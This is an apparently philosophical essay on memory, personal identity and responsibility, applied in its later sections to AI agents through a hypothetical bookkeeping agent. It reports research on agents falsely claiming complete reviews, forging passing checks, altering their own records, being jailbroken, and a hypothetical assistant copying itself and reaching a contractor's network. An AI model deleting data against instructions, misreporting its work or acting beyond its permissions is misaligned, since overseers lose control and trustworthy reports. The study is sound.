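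The US Supreme Court has ruled that the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments, bars a state from executing a prisoner whose mental illness prevents him from reaching a "rational understanding" of the reason for his execution. The Court applied that ruling in *Madison v. Alabama* (2019). Justice Kagan, writing for a majority of five, held that a prisoner can have this understanding even if he remembers nothing of the crime. Three justices dissented, mainly because they thought Madison's lawyer had changed his argument after the Court agreed to hear the case. By then the lawyer had conceded that memory loss alone does not bar an execution, so nobody was arguing that it does.

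Kagan points out that nobody alive remembers the American Civil War, yet people can understand it very well. She imagines someone who has forgotten her first day of school and later learns from her mother that the school sent her home for hitting a classmate. That person would easily understand the story. In the same way, a man who blacked out during a crime could learn what he had done and understand why the state wanted to punish him.

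The Court had given two reasons for sparing prisoners who lack rational understanding. An execution has no value as retribution if the prisoner cannot grasp the community's judgement on him, and killing someone in that condition offends humanity. Kagan writes that "moral values do not exempt the simply forgetful from punishment," because she thinks neither reason covers a prisoner who cannot remember his crime but can still understand his sentence.

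Memory loss can still matter if it comes with other problems. Kagan gives the example of a prisoner who has difficulty keeping any memories and soon forgets what he learns about his crime and sentence. Another prisoner might be unable to take in the information at all. The Court sent Madison's case back to Alabama because it was unsure whether the state court had realised that dementia, as well as delusions, could make a prisoner unfit for execution.

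To understand his punishment, a prisoner therefore needs the ability to retain what he learns more than he needs his own memory of the crime. If he has forgotten what he did, he can learn it from a trial record. But he cannot keep in mind how the crime and the punishment are connected if he forgets each explanation within the hour, even if he remembers the crime itself.

But someone can understand a punishment without deserving it. Locke's man who is punished for his identical twin's crime might understand why the state wants to punish the murderer, yet he would not deserve the punishment. Kagan could set this problem aside because a jury had already found Madison guilty. A Lockean could accept everything she says about understanding and still object that it does not address whether the man on death row is the person who committed the murder.

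### Owning an act without being the same person

That objection assumes that only the person who committed a crime can deserve punishment for it. This seems to follow from two simpler assumptions, that people are responsible only for their own actions and that an action is someone's own only if she is the person who did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* finds the link between identity and responsibility in Locke's remarks about owning actions, such as his remark about the severed finger.

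In 2012, David Shoemaker challenged the link between responsibility and personal identity. He agrees that responsibility requires ownership of an action but denies that ownership requires personal identity. He thinks an action can be someone's own because of how it relates to her psychology, for example by expressing what she cares about. Identity is also not enough to make an action someone's own. A man who knocks over a lamp during a seizure is the same man before and after, but breaking the lamp does not reflect on him.

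A standard thought experiment suggests that identity is not necessary for responsibility either. A surgeon divides a robber's brain and puts each half into a new body, and two people wake up with the robber's character, plans and memories. They are two different people, so they cannot both be the robber. If responsibility required identity, the robber could have the operation and leave nobody to blame. Most people would find it more natural to hold both survivors responsible. A philosopher who thinks identity is a deeper fact than any physical or psychological connection could consistently reply that one of them is the robber, but a court would have no way of finding out which.

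Some philosophers have separated responsibility from doing the act in other ways. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) argues that even if each agent lasted only a few seconds, people would still be responsible for most of their past actions. In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) describes a case in which Stringer, who wants Mouzone dead, truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone, as Stringer intended. Blomberg argues that Stringer can be fully blameworthy for the killing although Omar fired the gun. If he is right, people can sometimes be blamed for acts they did not do. The case offers only limited support for Shoemaker's view, though, because Stringer is to blame because of something he did himself, while the two people who wake up after the operation have not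 yet done anything.

On Shoemaker's argument, whether someone with amnesia can be blamed depends on psychology rather than identity. A defendant could not escape blame merely by showing that he counts as a different person without the memory, but he might still argue that he retains too little of the wrongdoer's outlook.

### Whether blameworthiness lasts

In *Synchronic and diachronic responsibility*, Andrew Khoury distinguishes an agent's responsibility for an act when she performs it (synchronic) from her responsibility for it later (diachronic). Wilson's synchronic responsibility for the robberies depended on what he was like and what he was doing that evening, and the crash could not change it. Whether he was still responsible when he woke up three weeks later is a question about diachronic responsibility. According to Khoury, most theorists assume that the answer depends only on personal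 identity. He thinks it depends on psychological connectedness, which, as Parfit noted, comes in degrees.

In *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, Khoury and Matheson (2018) argue that blameworthiness can diminish. Anyone who thinks it lasts forever, they argue, should be understood as claiming that a wrongdoer remains blameworthy simply by remaining the same person. But none of the leading theories of personal identity requires her to keep the distinctive psychological features she had when she did wrong. An animal can stay alive through any change of character, and a chain of overlapping memories can connect a cruel youth to a gentle old age. If remaining the same person were enough for her to remain blameworthy, her blameworthiness would have nothing to do with what she is like now, and they find this unacceptable.

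Parfit's ninety-year-old prizewinner would then be less blameworthy for his drunken brawl than he was at twenty. But the argument better supports the idea that a change of character reduces desert than the idea that forgetting does, because a wrongdoer can forget an offence and keep the attitude that led to it. Someone who counts memories among the connections that matter could say that forgetting reduces desert a little, but they would have to explain why losing a memory should count in the wrongdoer's favour when nothing else about him has improved.

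In *Still Guilty*, Randolph Clarke defends the view that someone who is once blameworthy for an act is always blameworthy for it, even if their character has changed and none of the relevant psychological states remain. He accepts some of what his opponents say about remorse, punishment and forgiveness but thinks it is compatible with permanent blameworthiness. For instance, a man who has apologised and served his sentence may have a right to have others stop reproaching him, but it doesn't follow that he is no longer guilty of the crime.

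In *Is blameworthiness terminable?* (2025), Clarke replies to a later paper by Matheson. Clarke can agree that people who blame someone now are evaluating him now, but he denies that anything after the offence can make the evaluation incorrect. He also raises the problem of blaming the dead. If blaming someone means attributing to him a flaw in his present attitudes, it is hard to see how anyone can fittingly blame a dead dictator, who has no attitudes. Matheson has tried to explain how blaming the dead works, but Clarke's view explains it more simply, since the dictator's death does not change the fact that he committed his crimes.

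Some of this dispute may be about what "blameworthy" means. Clarke seems right that the prizewinner is still guilty of injuring the policeman, and that a biographer would be wrong to leave the injury out when judging his life. Khoury and Matheson seem right that it can become less fitting to treat him as if he were still a brawler. Neither point does much to excuse someone who has merely forgotten his offence.

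Hadi Fazeli rejects both positions. In his dissertation he argues that a wrongdoer becomes less blameworthy as he receives the harm he deserves, and remains blameworthy even after death if he never receives it. On this account, forgetting the act would presumably not make him less blameworthy, unless losing the memory were itself part of the deserved harm.

Ordinary people's judgements about identity will not settle what an amnesic offender deserves. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* discusses Kevin Tobia's work on how the direction in which someone changes affects whether people judge him to be the same person. But people might say that a brutal man who has become gentle is "not the same person" and still want him to finish his sentence. To find out whether people think amnesia affects what an offender deserves, researchers would have to ask about punishment directly and vary the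 offender's memory without also varying his character.

### What people with amnesia can still do

Patients can lose their memories without a change of character. *The sense of diachronic personal identity* (Klein, 2012) describes D.B., a 79-year-old man whose brain had been short of oxygen after his heart stopped. D.B. could not recollect anything he had ever done or experienced, and he forgot new events within minutes. Klein and his colleagues twice asked him how well each personality trait on a list described him. His answers were consistent, and they matched the ratings of his daughter, who lived with him.

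D.B.'s other knowledge was patchy. He knew where he was born and which high school he had attended, but not the year of his birth or any childhood friend's name. He knew details of the Civil War but thought the British had discovered America in 1812. Klein concludes that people store knowledge of their own traits separately from their memories of particular events and from other facts about themselves. For example, D.B. could know that he was stubborn without recalling any time he had been stubborn.

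The test suggests that someone can have a settled character, and know what it is, without any episodic memory. But it involved only one patient, and his daughter was rating him as he was after his illness, so it does not show that his character had stayed the same. Klein adds that many patients with episodic amnesia still have a sense of themselves as lasting over time, and cites a 2012 review by the philosopher Carl Craver as further support.

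After a severe head injury, another patient, R.B., could recollect events that clearly involved him, but the memories did not feel like his own. If he remembered stealing a wallet in this way, he would have the information that Wilson lacked, but not the sense of ownership that Locke thought essential. It would be odd to excuse him for lacking that sense if he had known what he was doing when he took the wallet.

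Wilson could still do much of what people expect of someone who has done wrong. He could read the evidence, come to believe he had robbed Gerald Fells, and apologise to him. Leventhal thought a man of conscience in his position could be asked to hold himself to account. Wilson could not remember what he had been thinking when he took part in the robbery, so he would have to work out his reasons as a biographer would. His apology might lack something Fells wanted to hear, but it could still be sincere, and he could remember the next day that he had made it.

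D.B. would find this much harder. If he hurt someone and she told him so, he might well be sorry and apologize. A few minutes later he would have forgotten both the injury and the apology. If she wanted him to make amends the following week, she would first have to tell him again what he had done.

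## Does an AI agent's memory count as remembering its own acts?

If D.B. had written down what he did to the woman before he forgot it, he could have read the note a week later and apologised again. He would have known what he did, but most people would hesitate to say he remembered it. An AI agent that keeps notes is in a similar position after every job. Natangelo (2025) argues in *The Narrative Continuity Test* that the "memory" features of current products only put stored notes back into the model's input. Whether this is a kind of remembering depends partly on how the notes come to be written and read.

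### From Monday's deletion to Friday's answer

The first record of the deletion is a log, where the agent's software saves each command with the time and the ledger's response. If the software does this automatically, the log is a good guide to which invoices were deleted and when. But it contains only what the designers chose to capture, so it may include the delete command but not why the model treated the invoices as duplicates.

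The log of a long job is often too long to reread conveniently, so the model condenses it into a note. It might write that it "removed duplicate entries" and leave out the instruction to delete nothing. The note can also contain mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added four to-do files to a project that already had six, then reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14. When the user questioned this, the agent counted again and corrected the figure in its project-tracking file. If the user had not noticed, a later session could have started from the wrong number.

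The software then stores the note. Later notes may overwrite it, and a routine clean-up may merge it with others. DeChant recommends letting users add and delete an agent's memories but not letting the agent edit them. He worries, among other things, that an agent whose reward depends on its own record of its performance might get more reward by changing the record than by changing its conduct. Human storage is not perfectly stable either. There is evidence that recalling a memory destabilises it, so the brain has to store it again. Reading a text file does not change it, so in this respect the note is more reliable than a human memory.

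On Friday the software has to find the note, typically by searching for stored text that resembles the question. If the bookkeeper asks about "missing invoices" and the note mentions only "duplicate entries", the search may fail. In Natangelo's example, a user mentions a food allergy in one session and asks for help with meals four sessions later. The record of the allergy may still be in storage, but the software cannot use it if the search does not find it. The search can also return too much, such as an old note from a job where the firm did allow deletions.

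Finally, the software places what it has found in the context window, where space is limited. In a long conversation, the oldest text drops out first, whether or not it matters. Text that remains may still have little effect on the answer, because models use long inputs unevenly (Perrier and Bennett 2026, *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*).

A log may identify the agent only by an account name or a session number. The model adds the word "I" when it writes the note or answers the bookkeeper, and neither step guarantees that it uses the word correctly.

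### Two standards for episodic memory

DeChant reviews two views of what episodic memory requires. One comes from the psychologist Endel Tulving, who first distinguished episodic from semantic memory. He described recalling an episode as "mental time travel", a conscious awareness of the past event with an "experiential flavor". By this standard, an agent that gives a correct account of Monday remembers it only if the agent is conscious and experiences something like going back to Monday. There is no accepted test for whether a current agent is conscious, and its statement that it remembers is weak evidence, since it may only echo the training data. Some psychologists and philosophers who follow Tulving deny episodic memory even to animals, which they describe as "stuck in time".

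Other researchers set experience aside and ask whether an animal remembers what happened, where and when. The best-known evidence comes from scrub jays, birds that hide food and return for it later. In one experiment, the jays hid worms, which they prefer but which go bad, and peanuts, which keep. They searched for the worms after a short delay and the peanuts after a long one. They behaved as if they remembered what they had hidden in each place and how long ago. DeChant thinks AI agents could have at least the functional equivalent of this kind of memory.

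The bookkeeping agent arguably already has this kind of memory, at least when the search works. It can report what it deleted, from which ledger and on which day. Unlike a filing cabinet holding the same note, it can also use the information, for example by looking for a copy of the ledger from before Monday.

The jay experiment relies on the fact that a jay that knows when the worms were buried must have been there. But an agent can learn what happened, where and when from a file about an event in which it took no part. Since episodic memory is of events in which the rememberer took part, a test for agents must also establish who did it.

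### Three agents with the same note

Suppose three agents run on the same model with the same instructions, and each finds a note in its memory store that reads, "On Monday I deleted the client's invoices, although I had instructions not to." The first agent did delete them and wrote the note itself. The second looks after another client's books, and the firm gave it a copy of the first agent's note as a warning. A software fault put the note in the third agent's store, and no one deleted its client's invoices. If a bookkeeper asks each agent whether it deleted its client's invoices, all three may well answer yes, but only the first will be right.

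A language model's output depends on its weights and the text in its context window, apart from some randomness in the choice of words. All three agents here have the same weights and text, so the computations that produce their answers could be identical. If the first agent is conscious of the deletion as its own, then so are the other two, and Locke's "fatal error" has occurred twice.

The first agent differs from the others in how it got its note. It has the note because it deleted the invoices, and if it had archived them instead, the note would have been different. People usually require something similar of human memory. Someone with a vivid false memory of getting lost as a child may be unable to tell it from a real one, but that does not show that nobody ever remembers getting lost. In the same way, the first agent may remember the deletion even though the third cannot tell that its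 own memory is false. The bookkeeper would have to trace where each note came from to tell the agents apart.

People expect more of memory than the right history. When Anna remembers breaking a vase, she does not first learn that somebody broke it and then work out that it was her. She would have to work that out if she found an old school report stating that "pupil 14" broke a vase. Friday's agent is more like Anna with the report. It has to take the "I" in the note to refer to itself, and for two of the three agents that is a mistake. The question is whether the first agent has anything that would let it skip this step, as memory does for Anna.

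An agent may recognise its own writing, and researchers have found some signs of this. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models predict the next word with more certainty when they continue text they generated themselves than when they continue another model's text. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) finds an internal mark for a model's own material in 13 of 25 open-weight models. But *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that when models are asked outright whether they wrote a passage, most do poorly and rarely answer yes. *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls such recognition "amnesic authorship attribution" because it relies on regularities in the text rather than on recall.

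Better recognition would not help the first agent much. The second agent runs on the same model, so the note should seem just as familiar to it. Knowing who wrote a note is also different from knowing who did what it describes, since the same model could have written an equally familiar note about a deletion by a human employee.

An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) comes closer to showing a model remembering its own act. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, asked a model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced it to reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. He then inserted a pattern representing "bread" into the model's internal activity before the forced word. The model more often accepted the word as intended,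 and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Inserting the pattern after the forced word did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to have consulted its earlier internal activity, as well as the text, to decide whether the word was its own.

This looks like a rudimentary way of telling "I did that" from "that happened", although Lindsey could fool it. But it worked within a single conversation. By Friday, Monday's internal activity is gone and only the note is left. If the firm gave the agent Monday's full transcript, the model would recompute much the same internal activity, because that activity depends on the weights and the text. The second agent would do the same with that transcript, though.

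Labels strongly affect what a model treats as its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model shown its earlier answer tends to stick with it, but much less so when told that the answer came from another model. A heading on the note might therefore lead the second agent to treat the deletion as its own, and the first to disown it.

The third agent's best chance of catching an error in its note is to find other text that conflicts with it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 each chose the better of two responses, and the experimenter then calmly referred to the other response as the model's choice. With the model's original reasoning still in the conversation, nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1%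 and 33% of the time. When the first answer was instead just a label with no reasoning, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false claim, apparently by rereading the two responses, which an agent with only a false note to consult could not do.

People are not much better at this task. Wu also tested 50 human annotators, who failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Some who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests they retained some trace of it without realising. The third agent has no such trace, and in the ordinary design the first agent has none either, apart from the note.

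On this evidence, nothing first-personal distinguishes the first agent from the other two. That could change if developers built agents whose weights changed with each job, since Monday's work would then alter the first agent's weights but not the others'. For now, the first agent remembers the deletion only in the sense that Monday's events caused its true belief about them in the right way.

### How accurately agents report what they did

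Recent studies suggest that it is optimistic to assume, as we have so far, that the first agent's note is true. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models review tasks such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files for each task fitted in the model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. By this lenient standard, the agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

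In 52.8% of the runs in which an agent skipped at least one file, it claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 gave a misleading report in 59% of its incomplete runs and GPT-5.6-luna in 96%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Nobody had pressured the agents to hide anything, and the record of which files they had opened was in their own context, so forgetting is a poor explanation. An agent can give a false account even with an accurate record in front of it, and if it saves that account as a note, the error will carry over to the next session. The original agent could then end up in the third agent's position without any software fault.

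Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, 235 overstated what the work had achieved. Only 13 were wrong about whether or when the agent had done something, or what a particular action had changed.

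This suggests that the bookkeeping agent is more likely to be wrong when it claims that the ledger is tidy than when it claims that it deleted some invoices. But the 339 claims were found because users objected to them, and users may notice a broken feature more readily than a false statement about a command. Neither study measured how often agents admit to harmful acts they were told to avoid.

Agents also overlook their own mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in software tasks, agents' reasoning missed the error in 76% of cases, although failing tests often revealed it. It also found agents that simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, mostly in open-ended scientific tasks where no automatic check would expose them.

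A separate reader with access to the records can do much better. Yang and colleagues built a program on the model GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model caught 60% when simply asked to find them. The bookkeeper would therefore be wise to check Monday's log, or have another program check it, before relying on the agent's account.

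### Whether agents know their own reasons

The bookkeeper may also want to know why the agent deleted the invoices. A log is less helpful here, and the agent may construct an answer. In an experiment reported in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to choose secretly among ten options. It had not chosen anything, and its later answers were spread across all ten. Once it had named an option, its explanations supported that option. When the researchers put a secret choice and a reason into the context beforehand, the model gave that reason.

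The bookkeeping agent could likewise repeat a reason that was in Monday's note. If the note contained none, the agent would probably produce one that fitted the deletion. People do this too. Wu cites an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Models can sometimes do better than guess about themselves, though. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary characters. One character, Macbeth, chose between condos according to weights the researchers had randomly assigned to features such as ceiling height. The training examples showed Macbeth's choices but never the weights. When the researchers later asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature,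 the answers correlated with the weights that guided the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. Before training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos does not explain the result. Further training in giving accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75.

This is a kind of self-knowledge, but it is not memory of an act. The models made their choices and reported their weights in separate contexts, so they could not look back at any particular choice. Their self-knowledge resembles D.B.'s knowledge of his own traits. The bookkeeping agent might report that it tends to treat invoices for equal amounts as duplicates. That could be true even if Monday's deletion had another cause. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting at all.

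Lindsey sets a stricter test. To count as introspection, a model's report on an internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model also must not have inferred the state from reading its own output. Lindsey tested this by inserting a pattern for a concept, such as shouting, into a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, which performed best along with Opus 4, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to notice a concept. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". Training may improve it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work in which light training raised the rate at which models detected an inserted pattern to as high as 95.5%.

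Better introspection would help the agent on Monday more than on Friday. Friday's instance knows about Monday's reasons only from reading text that the model produced earlier, which Lindsey's test does not count as introspection. Its explanation could still be accurate. At best, it could repeat what an introspective agent wrote down on Monday.

### Talking like a stable self and being organised like one

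An agent can also give a correct account of its past and then ignore that account when it acts. Perrier and Bennett propose two scores to detect this. They treat an agent's identity as a set of ingredients, such as its role and the rules it follows. An ingredient is active at a given step if it is present where it can affect the model's next output. A rule in the memory store is not active until the software retrieves it.

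To calculate the scores, an evaluator divides the agent's activity into windows of several steps. The weak persistence score is the share of windows in which every ingredient is active at some step, even if at different steps. The strong persistence score is the share in which all the ingredients are active at the same step. The strong score can never be higher than the weak one, because every window that counts toward the strong score also counts toward the weak one.

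Suppose the firm examines ten of the bookkeeping agent's jobs, treating each as a window, and looks for two ingredients: the rule against deleting invoices and the record of Monday's mistake. Both ingredients become active at some point in nine jobs, giving a weak score of 0.9, but they are active at the same step in only four, giving a strong score of 0.4. During the other five jobs, a bookkeeper who asked first about the rule and later about the mistake might get two good answers and conclude that the agent had learned from the mistake. But the rule and the record could not have influenced a decision together at any step in those jobs. Perrier and Bennett describe an extreme case in which one ingredient is active only at even steps and the other only at odd steps. That agent has a weak score of 1 and a strong score of 0, and it fails every task that requires both ingredients at once.

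An agent can also describe itself to a user in a way that doesn't match how its software works. In another of Perrier and Bennett's examples, an agent assures a user that it never stores personal data while its memory module is saving the whole conversation to disk. They do not regard this as lying in a strong sense, because the model has no access to what the memory module is doing.

The strong score also has a gap, because it requires the ingredients to be active together at some step in the window, but not necessarily the step at which the agent issues a delete command. A firm worried about deletions would do better to make each such step its own window. Even then, a note in the context may have little effect on what the model does. Perrier and Bennett have not yet measured either score on working agents.

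The scores also don't depend on whether the agent's record is true. If the software placed the third agent's false note beside the rule before every command, that agent could have a perfect strong score, and it might be very careful with invoices because of a deletion that never happened.

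## Which part of an AI system would be the one responsible?

When the bookkeeper asks on Friday about the missing invoices, the instance that answers did not exist on Monday. It has the same weights as Monday's instance, reads Monday's note and sounds much the same. If anything in the system is responsible for the deletion, it could be the model, Monday's instance, the series of instances that the note connects, the character that seems to speak through them, or the whole group of agents working on the firm's books. The choice matters once someone copies the note, changes the weights or wants to penalise the culprit.

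Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem and ask which processes in a language model belong to the same mind, if any do. They mention responsibility as one reason to care, since people hold individuals responsible only for their own actions. They allow that different purposes may call for different answers. Douglas and colleagues, whose work they cite, ask instead what an AI might take itself to be and how this would affect its safety. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a list of six such self-conceptions: the weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage of models, a character, and a system together with its software and surroundings. An agent's opinion about what it is could affect which penalties it tries to avoid, but it wouldn't settle who deleted the invoices.

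### The model and the instance

Anyone with access to the weights can check whether two systems run on the same model, but few philosophers think users are talking to the model itself. Chalmers rejects that view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, for reasons that Beckmann and Butlin summarise. A model is an abstract function that need never run on a computer. It stays the same throughout a conversation, while whatever the user is talking to seems to change. It also behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires would explain everything it does.

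If the model were to blame for the deletion, every instance of the model would be too, including one that was helping a student with French verbs at the time. This is hard to believe if blame means anger or punishment, but more plausible if it means judging the model by what the deletion expresses about it. A tendency to override instructions could be built into the weights, in which case the deletion would reflect badly on the model wherever it runs, and the student would have some reason to worry too.

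The word "instance" can refer to the hardware that runs the model. Beckmann and Butlin explain that hardware is a poor candidate because a company may process one step of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California. A single processor may also handle many users' conversations at once, so the one that issued the delete command might have been answering someone else at the same time. Philosophers therefore usually prefer the "virtual instance", the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware it uses.

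The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that nothing lasts even within one conversation, because only the text so far and the similarity of the weights connect each step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model carries forward much more than text. As it processes each token (a word or part of a word), it stores intermediate results that later steps can use. In Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. Some of what passes along these links resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the line and shaped the words leading up to the rhyme.

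This is a good reply to Birch about Monday's job. The instance that issued the delete command may well have had something like a plan, and the plan may have lasted the whole job, but none of those links extends to Friday.

In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, the blogger timfduffy tentatively prefers to hold responsible the specific instance that made the choice. He compares blaming one instance for another's act to blaming him for what another version of him did in a different branch of the universe, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. He would accept responsibility for what he did in a very similar branch, but not in one that split off long ago. He also notes that today's models have little or no memory between conversations, though this reason is weaker for the bookkeeping agent, which has some. The branch analogy also fits two instances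 running side by side better than it fits Monday's and Friday's, because Friday's instance comes after Monday's and receives its note.

If the instance is responsible, the culprit was gone by Monday evening and nobody is left to blame on Friday, unless the firm saved the whole conversation and reopened it on the same model. Beckmann and Butlin think one could describe this either as the same instance continuing after an interruption or as a new instance that begins by reconstructing its predecessor's history. On the first description, the firm could bring the culprit back for questioning at any time.

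### The thread

Chalmers himself thinks that users talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". Beckmann and Butlin explain a thread as a sequence of virtual instances, each of which takes over the context of the conversation from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* uses an Amazon shopping cart as an example of a virtual entity. Computers in several parts of the world may track its contents, but the customer can still rely on it as a single thing that stays the same from page to page.

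The thread view differs from the virtual-instance view when a company switches models mid-conversation, for example to send a hard question to a stronger model. Chalmers thinks the same thread continues. Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind replaces the old one, because the new model cannot use the old model's stored intermediate results and has to compute its own from the start of the transcript. If the switch came after the words "His hunger", the new model would receive those words but not the plan to end on "rabbit", and might finish the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin admit that something similar could conceivably happen to a human through brain surgery, so the case doesn't strictly prove that the first mind is gone.

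If responsibility belongs to the thread, it passes to whatever takes over the record. The thread is the candidate closest to Locke's view, and it gives the memory store an obvious role. But Chalmers ties threads to conversations, and Monday's job and Friday's question are separate conversations. Only a note of a few sentences links them, whereas a model that takes over a conversation receives every word of it. If such a note is enough to continue a thread, then an agent in another office that received a copy as a warning would continue the thread too.

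A memory store may pass on behaviour as well as information. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested this with an agent that ran on GPT-4.1-mini and had a file describing its character. The original file called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original file but kept the memories. A second model rated how decisive the agent's answers were on five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The average was 2.0 with the original file and no memories, 7.0 with the new file, and 5.4 after the original file was restored, so about two-thirds of the change remained.

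The test was small, and no agent collected the same memories under the original file. The users' preferences might have made any agent more decisive, whatever its file said about its character. The memories did still affect how the agent behaved, and a defender of the thread view could reasonably argue from this that a thread passes on habits as well as facts. But a single note about some invoices might not have any such effect.

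### The character

Many people who use a chatbot feel that they are talking to someone with a recognisable manner and outlook. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that they may well be right. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they say that a thing has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour better than a description of its physical parts practically could. On this view, beliefs and desires are "real patterns", like the "glider" in Conway's Game of Life, a shape that travels across a grid as fixed squares switch on and off.

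Keeling and Street contrast a chatbot's character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If two people on the island tried to predict Wilson's behavior from his personality, Wilson would never do anything that could prove either of them wrong. But a chatbot's character can refuse a request that two people expected it to grant, and both would then revise their opinion of it in the same way. Keeling and Street do not claim that characters are conscious, so such a character might still fail Locke's test for being a person.

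Keeling and Street think a character exists in the conversation and not inside any particular model, so it can survive a change of model as long as the new model can play it faithfully. They compare this to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men take on. The comparison is less helpful for responsibility, because few people would punish the present Roberts for a ship that his predecessor sank. Keeling and Street could reply that each Roberts has a mind apart from the role, whereas they doubt that a language model has any mind apart from the characters it plays. If they are right, there is no one behind the character to blame, but it does not follow that the character deserves the blame.

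The character view does have an advantage if someone tampers with the agent. Keeling and Street accept that a character can change gradually over a conversation and remain the same character, much as a child becomes an adult. But a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to make a model abandon its usual restraints, may suddenly replace the character with a new one. If an intruder had jailbroken the bookkeeping agent on Monday and the new character had deleted the invoices, the usual character could plausibly deny responsibility on Friday. Locke thought that courts reason in much the same way when they don't punish the sane man for what the madman did.

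Beckmann and Butlin look for characters inside the model. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. The model became malicious in unrelated conversations, and when asked whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler. They take this and similar results as evidence that models have a few stable personas, each with its own pattern of internal activity. One view they consider treats every stretch of conversation in which the same model is in the same persona as part of one mind. The helpful assistant who deleted the bakery's invoices would then be the same individual as the one who was explaining French verbs, so this view has the same drawback as blaming the model.

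A character can also disappear while its record remains. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a personal agent called Paul that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, after a series of automated checks that it was still running, the agent stopped answering as Paul. It claimed that it could not message its user and referred to Paul as someone else. In later tests, Fraile Navarro removed the system-level text that describes who the agent is. Without it, a rich conversation with a human could keep the persona going, but a single automated check could end it. Restoring the text brought the persona back.

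The change was not always visible. Some agents without the text chatted appropriately but identified themselves as the underlying software when the subject of who they were came up. After some normal conversation, only 1 of 18 agents without the text still spoke as the persona, compared with all 17 that had kept it. Fraile Navarro concludes that information about a persona can stay in the record without the agent using "I" to mean that persona. If Paul had made a promise the day before, the agent might have been able to read it and still have taken it to be somebody else's.

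Alexander and Simon raise a more basic objection. They accept that personas can be consistent across instances but deny that this gives them persistent identity in the forensic sense. Two clerks from the same training course may be equally polite and make the same kinds of mistake, but nobody would hold one responsible for what the other did. A familiar manner on Friday is therefore weak evidence that the bookkeeper has found the one responsible.

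### The group

Some wrongs have no single author, as in the story that opens *How to Count AIs*. In 2030, a user lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out several cheap, simple agents to test the router. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. By then the simple agents no longer exist, and nobody can say where the one that approved the connection came from.

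Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think that several AI entities should count as one agent if they pursue a shared, coherent set of goals. In the bookkeeping case, one agent might have flagged the duplicates, another approved the list and a third issued the command. It might make more sense to blame all three together than to look for the worst offender. The risk is that an agent that only formatted the list would share the blame for a decision it had no chance to influence.

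### Five changes to the bookkeeping agent

The candidates give different answers if something happens to the memory store or the weights between Monday and Friday. Consider five possibilities:

1. The firm wipes the agent's memory.
2. It copies the memory to ten instances of the same model.
3. It moves the memory to an agent that runs on a different company's model.
4. The company that trained the model retrains the weights, and the firm keeps the memory.
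5. The firm merges the memory with that of its payroll agent, which runs on the same model.

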